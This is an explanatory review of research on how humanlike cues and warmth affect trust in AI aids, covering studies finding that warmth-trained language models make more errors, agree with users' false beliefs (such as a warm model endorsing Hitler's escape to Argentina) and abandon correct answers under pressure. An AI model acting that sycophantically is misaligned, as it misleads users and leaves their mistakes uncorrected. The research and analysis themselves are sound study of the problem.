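Users learn how reliable an aid is even more slowly when errors are rare. Suppose a user learns at once whether each answer is right, and wants evidence that favours one level of reliability over another by 20 to 1. Telling a 90% reliable aid from a 60% reliable one takes about 10 to 13 answers on average. Telling a 99% reliable model from a 95% reliable one takes about 73 to 121, even though the second makes five times as many mistakes. In the first 20 answers, 82% of users of the better model would see no errors, as would 36% of users of the worse one.

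Those figures assume that the user learns whether each answer was correct. A user who learns this for only one answer in ten, chosen at random, would need ten times as many answers, or roughly 730 to 1,210. By then the developer may well have replaced the model with a new version.

Real feedback is not a random sample either, because people find out only about the errors they notice and may count everything else as correct. If so, a model's apparent reliability is 100% minus the share of answers with errors they notice. The table applies this formula to two invented models.

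| Share of errors noticed | 90% model appears | 60% model appears | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 50% | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 20% | 98% | 92% | 6 points |
| 5% | 99.5% | 98% | 1.5 points |

When users notice only a fifth of a language model's errors, a large difference in reliability between models looks small to them, and they overestimate the less reliable model most. More experience won't correct this, because they count each unnoticed error as a success. Their trust would therefore vary little with reliability even if they responded perfectly to everything they saw and the model had no humanlike cues.

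Cohn and colleagues' participants also said they would be more likely to verify answers about health and medications than about careers and travel. It makes sense to check more where mistakes are dangerous, but people then learn less about a model's reliability on subjects they worry about less. What they learn from checking one subject may not hold for another.

A humanlike style could affect this learning without changing how people weigh the evidence they have. If a friendly manner discouraged checking, so that users noticed 20% of errors instead of 50%, the apparent gap between the two models would fall from 15 points to 6. There is little evidence for such an effect. The synthetic voice in Cohn and colleagues' 2024 experiment did not change people's stated intention to check. But Kim and colleagues' participants searched the web for 34% of answers that expressed doubt in the first person,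 compared with 23% of answers that expressed no doubt, so the wording of an answer can at least influence whether people look for its errors.

Feedback would not solve the whole problem. In the 2026 experiments with consistently wrong assistants, people given feedback could rate an assistant as unreliable and still follow most of its advice.

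## Language models trained to be warmer

The experimenters in the earlier sections could make an aid more humanlike without changing how often it was right. This is harder with a language model, because training it to sound friendlier also alters the network that produces its factual claims, so warmth and accuracy can change together. A warm tone may then indicate how reliable the model is, even if no designer intended it to.

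That information can favor either the friendlier or the plainer chatbot. Suppose a company's old chatbot has a flat tone and is right 70% of the time. Its new chatbot is friendly and right 85% of the time, but would have been right 90% of the time without the training that made it friendly. Users should trust the friendly chatbot more than the old one, but less than a version of the new one without that training. The friendly manner is the same in every answer, so unlike the ship-recognition aid's rising tone, it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

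### Five models and 3,667 rewritten answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training models to be warmer makes them less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that ChatGPT users had donated, and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself) on the rewritten conversations, which means they continued each model's training on this small set of examples.

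The rewriting prompt in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) asked GPT-4o to add warmth through empathy, reassurance, informal language, an inclusive "we" and validation of users' feelings. A model trained on examples that validate feelings could easily learn to endorse beliefs as well. The results may therefore not apply to a warm manner that leaves out the validation.

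The researchers prompted GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail and compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the answers, or about 220, could have lost or softened some of their content. A model trained on those answers would learn to be vague directly from the data.

The original and warm versions of each model then answered 500 questions from each of three tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative). They also answered 125 questions from a test of whether a model promotes conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

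The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and tests.

In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. None of the four averages reaches 10, so that range must describe particular combinations of model, test and message. The press release, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), gives the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase. The average relative increase across the tests was larger, at 60%, because the original models made few errors on some of them. The 7.4-point average is the best single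 figure for an ordinary question.

### Sad users and false beliefs

People often tell a chatbot how they feel or what they already think. To imitate this, Ibrahim and colleagues added sentences to the same questions. Some expressed an emotion, and others described the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake. The gap in error rates between warm and original models widened from 7.4 points to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

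In other versions, the user stated a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. This tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Both kinds of model made more errors when the user stated a wrong answer, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In one example from the press release, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and says he thinks so. The original model answers no, while the warm model answers that many people believe he did and mentions declassified documents in support.

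The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief, so only about 4 points of that 11-point gap could be extra sycophancy. Some of those 4 points could also arise because a false belief makes questions harder for both versions. The regression implies that warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5, which adds 7 points if the original model is wrong 19% of the time and 10 points if it is wrong 35% of the time. Any message that makes questions harder for both versions will therefore widen the gap. But multiplying the odds by that amount can never add more than about 10.6 points. The gap was 11.9 points for sad users and 12.1 for users who expressed both an emotion and a false belief, so these messages do seem to have strengthened the effect of warmth training on errors.

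### Separating warmth from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training examples are about, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often, except that Llama-8b, the smallest model, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but allowing for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

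In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. If fine-tuning on ShareGPT were enough to cause the errors, these cold models should have made them too. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the comparisons. Instructing the original models to be warm, without training them, also reduced accuracy, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

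Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that another control is needed, trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They rebuilt the ShareGPT training set with 15,870 conversations, almost ten times as many as before, and trained separate versions of three models on the unaltered answers and on warm rewrites. The table gives each version's average accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, calculated from their results.

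| Model | Original | Trained on unaltered answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Training on the unaltered answers did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is "distribution shift", meaning that training on long, casual conversations prepares a model poorly for short factual questions. That seems right for these three models. The warm tone could still have lowered scores by a point or two, since each difference between the last two columns has a margin of error of about 3 points.

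Warmth may still have done harm in the earlier experiment. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which seem to lose more general ability in fine-tuning, as Llama-8b did for Ibrahim and colleagues. The cold models that fine-tuning did not harm were larger and were trained on far less ShareGPT data. Both results could be correct, with fine-tuning causing most of the damage in small models and warmth causing most of it in large ones. Neither experiment can confirm this, because Ibrahim and colleagues had no cold versions of their two smallest models and Shi and colleagues trained no large models.

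Shi and colleagues' results are even less informative about sycophancy. On their test, the original models avoided agreeing with the user only 4% to 6% of the time, so training them to be warmer could hardly have made them worse.

Their results on emotional messages also differ from the earlier ones. When questions came with expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation, models usually resisted sycophancy slightly better and were more honest under pressure, but their medical reasoning mostly got worse. The original Llama's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred upset users to crisis services instead of answering. A version of Llama trained to be warm lost only 4 points, so there was no sign that warmth made emotional users worse off.

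### From errors to overreliance

The argument that warm models cause overreliance has three premises: warmth raises trust, training models to be warmer increases their errors, and users don't notice the errors. If all three hold, users trust warmer models more even though they are less reliable.

The argument holds even if warmth has no effect on trust, because if a model gets worse and nobody notices, trust will exceed its reliability by more than before. Whether users notice matters most. To users who notice only a fifth of a model's errors, as in one of the previous section's examples, a 7.4-point loss in accuracy would look like a loss of 1.5 points, and few of them could detect that.

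Sycophantic errors are probably the hardest to notice, because they match what the user already thinks. Someone who believes that Hitler escaped to Argentina has little reason to check an answer that agrees. Common measures of reliance can miss these errors too. The relative measures in Raees and Papangelis's review leave out cases where the user's first answer and the model's advice are both wrong, which is what happens when a model endorses a user's mistake. The endorsement doesn't change the user's answer, but it does harm by leaving the mistake uncorrected.

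Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, come closest to testing the user's side of the argument. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and the other half saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

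People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Warmth didn't change how much they checked, even though there was a search button below the answer. Checking depended mainly on the person. Some participants checked every answer, and others saw no need to check any.

This is direct evidence that warmth can increase reliance on bad advice, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants made only about 300 decisions on wrong answers with each version of the chatbot, so the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points. If warmth raised agreement only with wrong answers, it made people worse at telling good advice from bad. But people may already have accepted nearly all the right answers, leaving no room for an increase there. Participants also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating its warmth at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

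None of the participants in these studies used a model that warmth training had made less accurate. Yazan and colleagues set accuracy at 50% for both chatbots, and Ibrahim and colleagues had no users in their main experiment. Researchers have tested the claims about trust, errors and whether people notice those errors separately, with different kinds of warmth. To test the whole argument, they could have people use an original model and its warmth-trained version for several weeks, then compare how accurate people think each one is with how accurate it actually is.

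### Praise, agreement and trust

Warmth training can make a model both friendlier and more agreeable, and these changes may affect trust differently. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot either complimented participants or kept a neutral, professional tone, and it either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides.

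The effect of agreement on how authentic the chatbot seemed depended on its tone.

| Tone | Agreed with the user | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants rated the chatbot's authenticity from 1 to 7, and those who gave higher ratings also trusted it more. Sun and Wang conclude that a chatbot's agreement reduces trust when it also compliments the user and increases trust when its tone is neutral. In written comments, 26 participants whose chatbot agreed with them and complimented them were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Some participants whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because their arguments were good.

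If this is right, a chatbot that agrees with people in a plain tone is more dangerous than an obviously sycophantic one, because its agreement looks like independent confirmation, while heavy praise puts people on their guard. A model trained to be warmer might then lose some of the trust that its agreement would otherwise gain.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The interaction was only just significant (p = .033). Agreement lowered authenticity by 0.48 points in the complimentary version (95% interval for the change about −1.0 to +0.1) and raised it by 0.38 in the neutral version (about −0.2 to +0.9). Both intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, include zero. Participants also rated the complimentary chatbot as barely more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81). Sun and Wang infer the effect on trust from a statistical model in which authenticity influences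 trust, but participants rated both in the same questionnaire, so the model can't establish which influenced the other.

The compliments also had an opposite effect, making the chatbot seem more like human company, and people who felt this trusted it more. Because views on self-driving cars are a matter of opinion, the chatbot's answers could not be right or wrong. The experiment can therefore show what makes people trust an agreeable chatbot, but not whether they trust it more than its reliability warrants.

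Other studies have found that a model's agreement with users can raise or lower their trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses as 9% better and had more confidence in its ability and integrity. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a model, and those whose model agreed with factual mistakes trusted it less by the end. People may enjoy agreement about themselves, because nothing contradicts it, but resent agreement about facts once they discover the facts were wrong. If so, sycophancy will raise trust mostly where users can't check what the model says, which is also where they are least likely to correct misplaced trust.

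### Warm models that stay accurate

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that all warmth training lowers accuracy, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. In a related approach, Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from material close to their tests, including mathematics, medicine and emotional support, and had GPT-4o write warm answers to all of it. On the same three factual tests as before, Llama's average accuracy didn't change, Qwen's fell by 1.0 point and DeepSeek's fell by 0.7.

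So warm training need not make a model much less accurate. But the experiment had no version trained on plain answers to the same material, the control that Shi and colleagues found missing from the earlier work. Training on questions similar to those in the tests may have improved accuracy and hidden a loss caused by the warm tone. The models may not have become much warmer, either. On a test of counselling responses scored by an AI judge, Llama gained 0.14 points and DeepSeek 0.09, while Qwen's score fell. Warm training on ShareGPT raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. On the researchers' own empathy measures, however, warm-trained versions ranked above the alternatives in 17 of 18 comparisons.

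The warm models also became less honest. One test puts a model under pressure and checks whether it contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally. Honesty fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. With a margin of error of about 12 points, the fall is clear only for Llama, though all three scores fell. The models could still answer correctly but were less likely to keep to that answer under pressure. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this failure, which is what one would expect from a model that had learned to avoid conflict.

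Shi and colleagues also trained versions that changed tone with the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user was wrong and warm for emotional support. These were more honest than the uniformly warm versions in all three models. Llama also avoided sycophancy more than twice as often as before, though it was still sycophantic about 90% of the time. Prompts can limit warmth in a similar way without training. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything cut its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%, while telling it to be warm only about emotional content gave the best score of the eight prompts tested.

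Other work from 2026 suggests that the link varies between models and that sycophancy can have other causes. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 open-weight models play more and less agreeable characters. In some models the more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, but in others there was no link or the opposite one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the pressure towards sycophancy in training to how developers write the scoring instructions for the AI judge that rewards a model's answers. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by rewriting those instructions, and might not have to make the model colder.

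Tests on newer models have mostly varied something other than warmth. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without a description of the user. The description made the models more emotionally accommodating, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. The largest model in either warmth-training experiment was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Companies also use more elaborate training than a few thousand rewritten conversations, so the 7.4-point rise can't be read as an estimate for the friendly chatbots people use now.

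## Why the experiments disagree

People relied more on a diabetes app when it showed a doctor's photograph, but the men who took a placebo in de Visser and colleagues' 2017 study relied less on humanlike advisers. People entrusted no more points to a friendly chatbot than to a plain one, but people accepted more wrong answers from a warm one. The experiments differ in so many ways that few of them tested the same thing, so these results are less contradictory than they look.

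In the table, "not tested" means the study's design could not measure the effect, and "unclear" means the published results are not enough to tell whether there was one. "None found" means there was no significant difference, though a small study can miss a real effect.

| Experiment | Humanlike cue | Aid's reliability | How people could judge it | Measure | Sample | Effect on level | Effect on sensitivity | Effect on discrimination |
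|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues, diabetes app | Doctor's photograph | 67% | Feedback | Ratings, reliance score | 90 | Higher reliance | Not tested | Unclear |
| Pak and colleagues, rated scenarios | Doctor's age and gender | 45%, 70%, 95% | Stated on screen | Ratings | 107 | Small differences between doctors | Differed between doctors; plain version not tested | Not tested |
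| De Visser and colleagues, 2016 | Avatar or human | Falling | Experience | Trust | Three experiments | Varied as advice worsened | Smaller fall in trust | Unclear |
| De Visser and colleagues, 2017 (placebo group) | Avatar or human | 100%, 50% | Experience | Trust, following advice | 84 men, including the oxytocin group | Lower | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hapsari and colleagues | Speaker, robot or human | 100% falling to 0% | Experience | Ratings, decisions | 60 | Varied as advice worsened | Little evidence of a smaller fall | Unclear |
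| Kulms and Kopp, puzzle | Virtual or human partner | Good or bad advice | Visible on the board | Ratings, advice taken | 55 in the first experiment | Brief rise in the first, none found in 2019 | None found | Not tested |
| Carter and colleagues, face | Robot's face | 50% | Feedback | Ratings, d′ | 93 | Ratings: none found; reliance: unclear | Unclear | None found |
| Carter and colleagues, informative voice | Rising tone on errors | 50% | Feedback, tone | Ratings, d′ | 93 | Higher ratings; reliance: unclear | Unclear | Much better |
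| Maehigashi and Yamada | Robot or "human" partner | No answers shown | No way to tell | Ratings, tasks handed over | 89 | Doubtful | Not tested | Not tested |
| Roesler | Introduction as "Paul" | One error after a perfect start | List of correct moves | Ratings | 51 | None found | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kim and colleagues | First-person doubt | 50% | Web search | Agreement, accuracy | 404 | Lower agreement | Not tested | Possibly better |
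| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, informal style, warmth | Not varied | No way to tell | Ratings, points entrusted | 2,400 | None found overall | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm wording | 50% | Web search | Agreement | 199 | More wrong answers accepted | Not tested | Unclear |

Only three rows have a result on whether people respond less to reliability when an aid is humanlike instead of plain. De Visser and colleagues found in 2016 that trust in humanlike agents fell less. Hapsari and colleagues found little sign of this, and in Kulms and Kopp's puzzle people responded to the quality of the advice whoever gave it. Christoforakos and colleagues, whose participants rated robots, also found that humanlike design did not significantly change how much competence mattered.

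The largest experiments can't help settle whether trust follows reliability, because they didn't vary how often the aid was right. Kim, Schimmelpfennig, Yazan and their respective colleagues ran these experiments, with between 199 and 2,400 participants in each. Hapsari and colleagues did vary the aid's reliability, but with 60 participants, and Kulms and Kopp did so with 55 in their first experiment.

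### What the pooled studies measured

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which helps when each one is small. *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism of human-like faces* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) described 46 studies that compared interfaces with and without a humanlike character, and pooled 25 of them. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variation in results, which is a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the face would score higher than a random person who didn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the face had no effect.

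The effect was significantly larger on questionnaire and interview responses than on behaviour. Carter and colleagues quote 2% for both, so rounding must hide the difference. But the behaviour in these studies was mostly task performance and memory, and neither measures reliance on advice. The ratings also combined trust with liking. The 2.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how much faces increase reliance, though it is a useful guide to how much they matter in interfaces.

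According to Carter and colleagues, Yee and colleagues also worried that even this small effect might come from participants trying to please the experimenter. Averaging many studies wouldn't remove that bias if they all shared it.

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled 187 effect sizes from 78 robot studies with about 6,000 participants in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*. On average, humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, and the researchers found no benefit for task performance. A humanlike design can therefore make a robot seem more pleasant or intelligent without improving people's performance.

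In *To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI*, Reuter, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025) began with a scoping review of the research and found that studies defined and measured humanlikeness very inconsistently. To compare cues on equal terms, they then ran two online conjoint analyses, in which people judged systems that combined several features, so that the researchers could work out how much each feature contributed to their judgments. The features were name, appearance, voice and communication style.

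Voice and style had significant effects on how human a system seemed, and voice had a slightly stronger effect on how trustworthy it seemed. More humanlike versions of all four features made systems seem more trustworthy. But Reuter and colleagues did not include accuracy among the features, so participants could not weigh a pleasant voice against a worse accuracy record. Adding an accuracy figure to each system would be a simple way to test whether a human voice makes people give that figure less weight, at least in their ratings.

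Other pooled studies have examined what strengthens or weakens the effect of humanlikeness, but they do not name reliability as a factor. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive link between humanlikeness and trust. The link was stronger when the machine acted as a servant than as a collaborator, and stronger in remote than in face-to-face interaction. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of research on chatbots, compares cultures. Miederer (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, considers the functional, psychological and social risks of a customer-service task.

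*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses towards text-based conversational agents* (Klein, 2025) gathered 800 effect sizes from experiments with text chatbots. The outcomes include attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour, so an overall average would again be a poor measure of whether people follow advice. No meta-analysis published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether humanlike cues change how people respond to reliability.

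### One average, several interactions

An average effect can't show how the effect differs between reliable and unreliable aids. Suppose researchers test a humanlike cue on one reliable aid and one unreliable aid, and it raises trust by 0.32 standard deviations on average, as in Yee and colleagues' pooled result. Each row of the table below has that average. The last column gives the number of people researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction, if they divided everyone equally among four separate groups.

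| Rise in trust, reliable aid | Rise in trust, unreliable aid | Average rise | Interaction | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 | +0.64 | 310 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | – |
| 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.16 | 4,900 |
| 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 1,230 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | −0.64 | 310 |

The cue makes people more sensitive to reliability in the first row and less sensitive in the last. A meta-analysis that recorded only the average would give the same result for both, however many studies it included.

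Detecting the average rise takes about 310 people in every row. In the extreme case where the cue affects only one of the two aids, detecting the interaction takes the same number, because the interaction has twice the standard error but is also twice as large as the average rise. If the cue raises trust in the unreliable aid three times as much as in the reliable one, the interaction is half as large and takes four times as many people to detect, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed. If the two rises are 0.24 and 0.40, the interaction halves again and takes 16 times as many.

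It is hard to get around this by comparing the effects of the cues across published studies with more and less reliable aids, because the studies also differ in many other ways. The diabetes app was more reliable than the ship-recognition aid, but it also had a different task and a different picture, and any of the three could explain a difference in results.

It would be better to calculate the interaction between humanlikeness and reliability within each experiment that varied both, then average the results, because the task and the humanlike cue stay the same within each experiment. But there are too few such experiments for the average to be precise. Four experiments of 60 people each, with each person in only one condition, would together have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.72 standard deviations, which is more than twice the average effect of a face.

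### Mixed results from small samples

Small experiments will disagree even if a cue has the same effect in all of them. Suppose a face always raises trust by 0.32 standard deviations, and ten teams each test it on 60 people, 30 with the face and 30 without. Two or three teams would probably find a significant effect. The others would find none, and in about one of the ten experiments, the group with the face would trust the aid less. A reviewer who counted the results would call the evidence mixed and look for reasons why the experiments differed.

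The teams that found a significant effect would also overestimate it. With 60 people, a difference has to reach about 0.51 standard deviations to be significant, so every significant rise would be at least one and a half times the true one. For an interaction, the threshold is about 1.01 standard deviations. A journal that preferred significant results would therefore publish large effects that later teams would fail to repeat. This could be part of the reason the small diabetes experiment and Kopka and colleagues' much larger comparison differ.

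Carter and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, some of which found that humanlike features raised trust, while others, with a bomb-disposal robot, a pothole-finding drone and an industrial robot, found no effect on behaviour. They conclude that the effect of humanlike features is inconsistent, often small and usually confined to ratings. There is good evidence that the effect is small, but it may not be inconsistent, because a small and perfectly consistent effect would have produced many of the same results.

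Chance is a much less likely explanation for significantly *lower* trust. If the true effect were a rise of 0.32, fewer than one in 1,000 experiments with 60 people would find a significant fall. But trust was lower for more humanlike agents in the 2017 placebo group, and Carter and colleagues cite two more cases, a computer tutor and an industrial robot whose face people found distracting. A few of these results could be flukes, because papers usually report several tests, but humanlike cues probably do lower trust in some settings.

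A small study that finds no significant effect is only weak evidence that there is none. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that a face has no effect on trust and that it raises trust by 0.32 standard deviations. A null result from an experiment with 60 people should raise their belief in no effect from 50% to only about 55%, because such experiments would find nothing significant 95% of the time if the face had no effect and about 76% of the time if it raised trust by that much.

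If the interaction were 0.32, the same experiment would miss it about 90% of the time. Someone who was 50% sure there was no interaction would be only 51% sure after a null result, compared with 83% if the experiment had included 1,230 people. So Roesler's failure to find that the name Paul changed the fall in trust should hardly alter anyone's opinion, and neither should the failure to find that Sam changed how people responded to good and bad suggestions.

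A confidence interval is more useful than a report of "no significant effect" because it shows which effects the data make unlikely. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' interval for points entrusted to the chatbot reached only about +0.12 standard deviations, well below Yee and colleagues' average of 0.32, so the difference needs an explanation other than sample size. The reason may be that entrusting points to a chatbot has little to do with the liking and trust that the older studies asked about.

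### Explanations that fit some of the results

The distinction between decorative and informative cues explains the clearest result on discrimination, the success of SAM's informative voice. But nearly every other cue in the comparison was decorative, and their effects on trust or reliance still differed. The distinction therefore can't explain why a doctor's photograph increased reliance and an avatar reduced it.

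Another common explanation, that humanlike cues change what people say but not what they do, doesn't hold in general. It fits the 2019 puzzle and an investment game that Carter and colleagues describe, in which people preferred robots with more realistic faces but entrusted them with no more money. But the older adults using the diabetes app relied more on the version with the doctor without rating it as more trustworthy, and Sam affected people's first request for help but not their ratings. Warm wording and expressions of doubt also changed how often people agreed with a chatbot.

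It may fail partly because "ratings" covers too many different things. Mehrotra and colleagues divide ideas about appropriate trust into beliefs, intentions and actions. Someone can believe that an aid is trustworthy, intend to follow it and then reject a suggestion that looks wrong. The rated diabetes scenarios measured belief and intention together, whereas Kulms and Kopp counted actions. A cue might affect any one of these, so studies that measure different ones can get different results without either being wrong.

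Perhaps first impressions affect trust but matter less as people gain experience. That would fit with Sam's brief influence, and with the finding that people initially trusted an AI more than a human partner, but no longer did once both had given wrong answers. It might also fit with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the link with trust is stronger in remote interaction, if people who meet a machine online see less of how it performs. But remote studies differ from face-to-face ones in other ways, such as the kind of agent they use.

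Two of the medical experiments fit this explanation badly. The doctor's photograph increased reliance despite repeated feedback. Kopka and colleagues' doctor had no significant effect when participants made only one decision, although a first impression should have mattered most then. Researchers could test the idea much better by publishing reliance for each trial, or at least for the first and last parts of the session, instead of one average.

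How people learn an aid's reliability may affect their trust, separately from how long they use the aid. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Wang and colleagues of an aid for identifying friend and foe in combat. People who had not been told the aid's reliability had less trust in it and relied on it less than those who had. People may therefore start with different levels of trust in equally reliable aids if one experiment shows "95% reliable" on the screen and another lets them work it out. De Visser and colleagues' 2016 results suggest that a face matters more when people are unsure, so it could have a larger effect in the second experiment.

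The experiments by de Visser, Maehigashi and their colleagues included a supposed human adviser, and believing that the adviser was a person probably explains some of the larger differences they found. But this belief doesn't always have the same effect. Miederer starts from the finding that customers view automated service agents less favourably than human ones, while the men in the 2017 placebo group trusted the computer most. Customers may want a service agent to understand them, while a player guessing numbers may want an adviser that can calculate. This fits Rieger and colleagues' evidence that the human's expertise matters.

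Results on the machine's role conflict so far, though they should agree if the task determines whether seeming human is an advantage. Kopp and colleagues found that a humanlike description of an industrial robot raised trust only when people read that the relationship was cooperative. Zhou and colleagues found that humanlikeness was less strongly linked to trust when the relationship was collaborative than when it was servant-like. The first result comes from a single experiment and the second from comparing different studies, so neither is decisive.

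Explanations based on culture have a similar problem. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis, reports that humanlikeness influences trust in chatbots more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and less as individualism increases. But in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, one of the humanlike designs reduced self-reported trust in Japan. That result is uncertain, but it is not what one would expect from the meta-analysis.

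### One agent each or several side by side

An experiment needs fewer people if each person uses several versions of an aid instead of one. People are then compared with themselves, so someone who trusts everything, or nothing, adds less noise. In the earlier example, detecting an interaction of 0.32 took about 1,230 people split into four separate groups. It would take about 310 if everyone used both a reliable and an unreliable aid but saw only the humanlike or only the plain design, and about 150 if everyone used all four versions. The last two figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between one person's scores with different versions.

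Seeing several versions also changes what people notice. The students in the ship-recognition experiment, who each saw only one picture, rated the robot's face and the camera eye about equally humanlike. The 17 people in the follow-up saw both and rated the face about 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale. The comparison isn't perfect, because the follow-up group was older (43 on average, compared with 21) and had not used the aid. But Carter and colleagues point out that earlier studies with the same questionnaire also tended to find differences between appearances when each person saw more than one version.

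A larger difference in humanlikeness does not necessarily produce a larger difference in trust. Participants who compare a face with a lens can easily tell which looks more human, but they can also guess what the experimenter is interested in. Yee and colleagues' concern about people trying to please the experimenter therefore applies more strongly to side-by-side designs. Showing each version to a separate group reduces the problem but does not remove it.

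Experience with one aid can also carry over to the next, as it may have done with Hapsari and colleagues' four agents. Varying the order of the agents between people keeps the same agent from always having the advantage of coming first, but people still remember what they learned from earlier agents. Comparing only the first agent each person met would avoid the problem but discard three quarters of the data.

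In the experiments compared here, side-by-side designs don't consistently produce larger effects on trust. Hapsari and colleagues used one and found little evidence of resilience, while Pak and colleagues found higher reliance with separate groups. The two designs also match different situations outside the laboratory. A patient whose clinic supplies a single app is like a participant in a separate group, with no plain version to compare it with. Someone choosing between two chatbots sees both, and a face or voice may influence that choice even if it has little effect on how much they rely on the chatbot afterwards.
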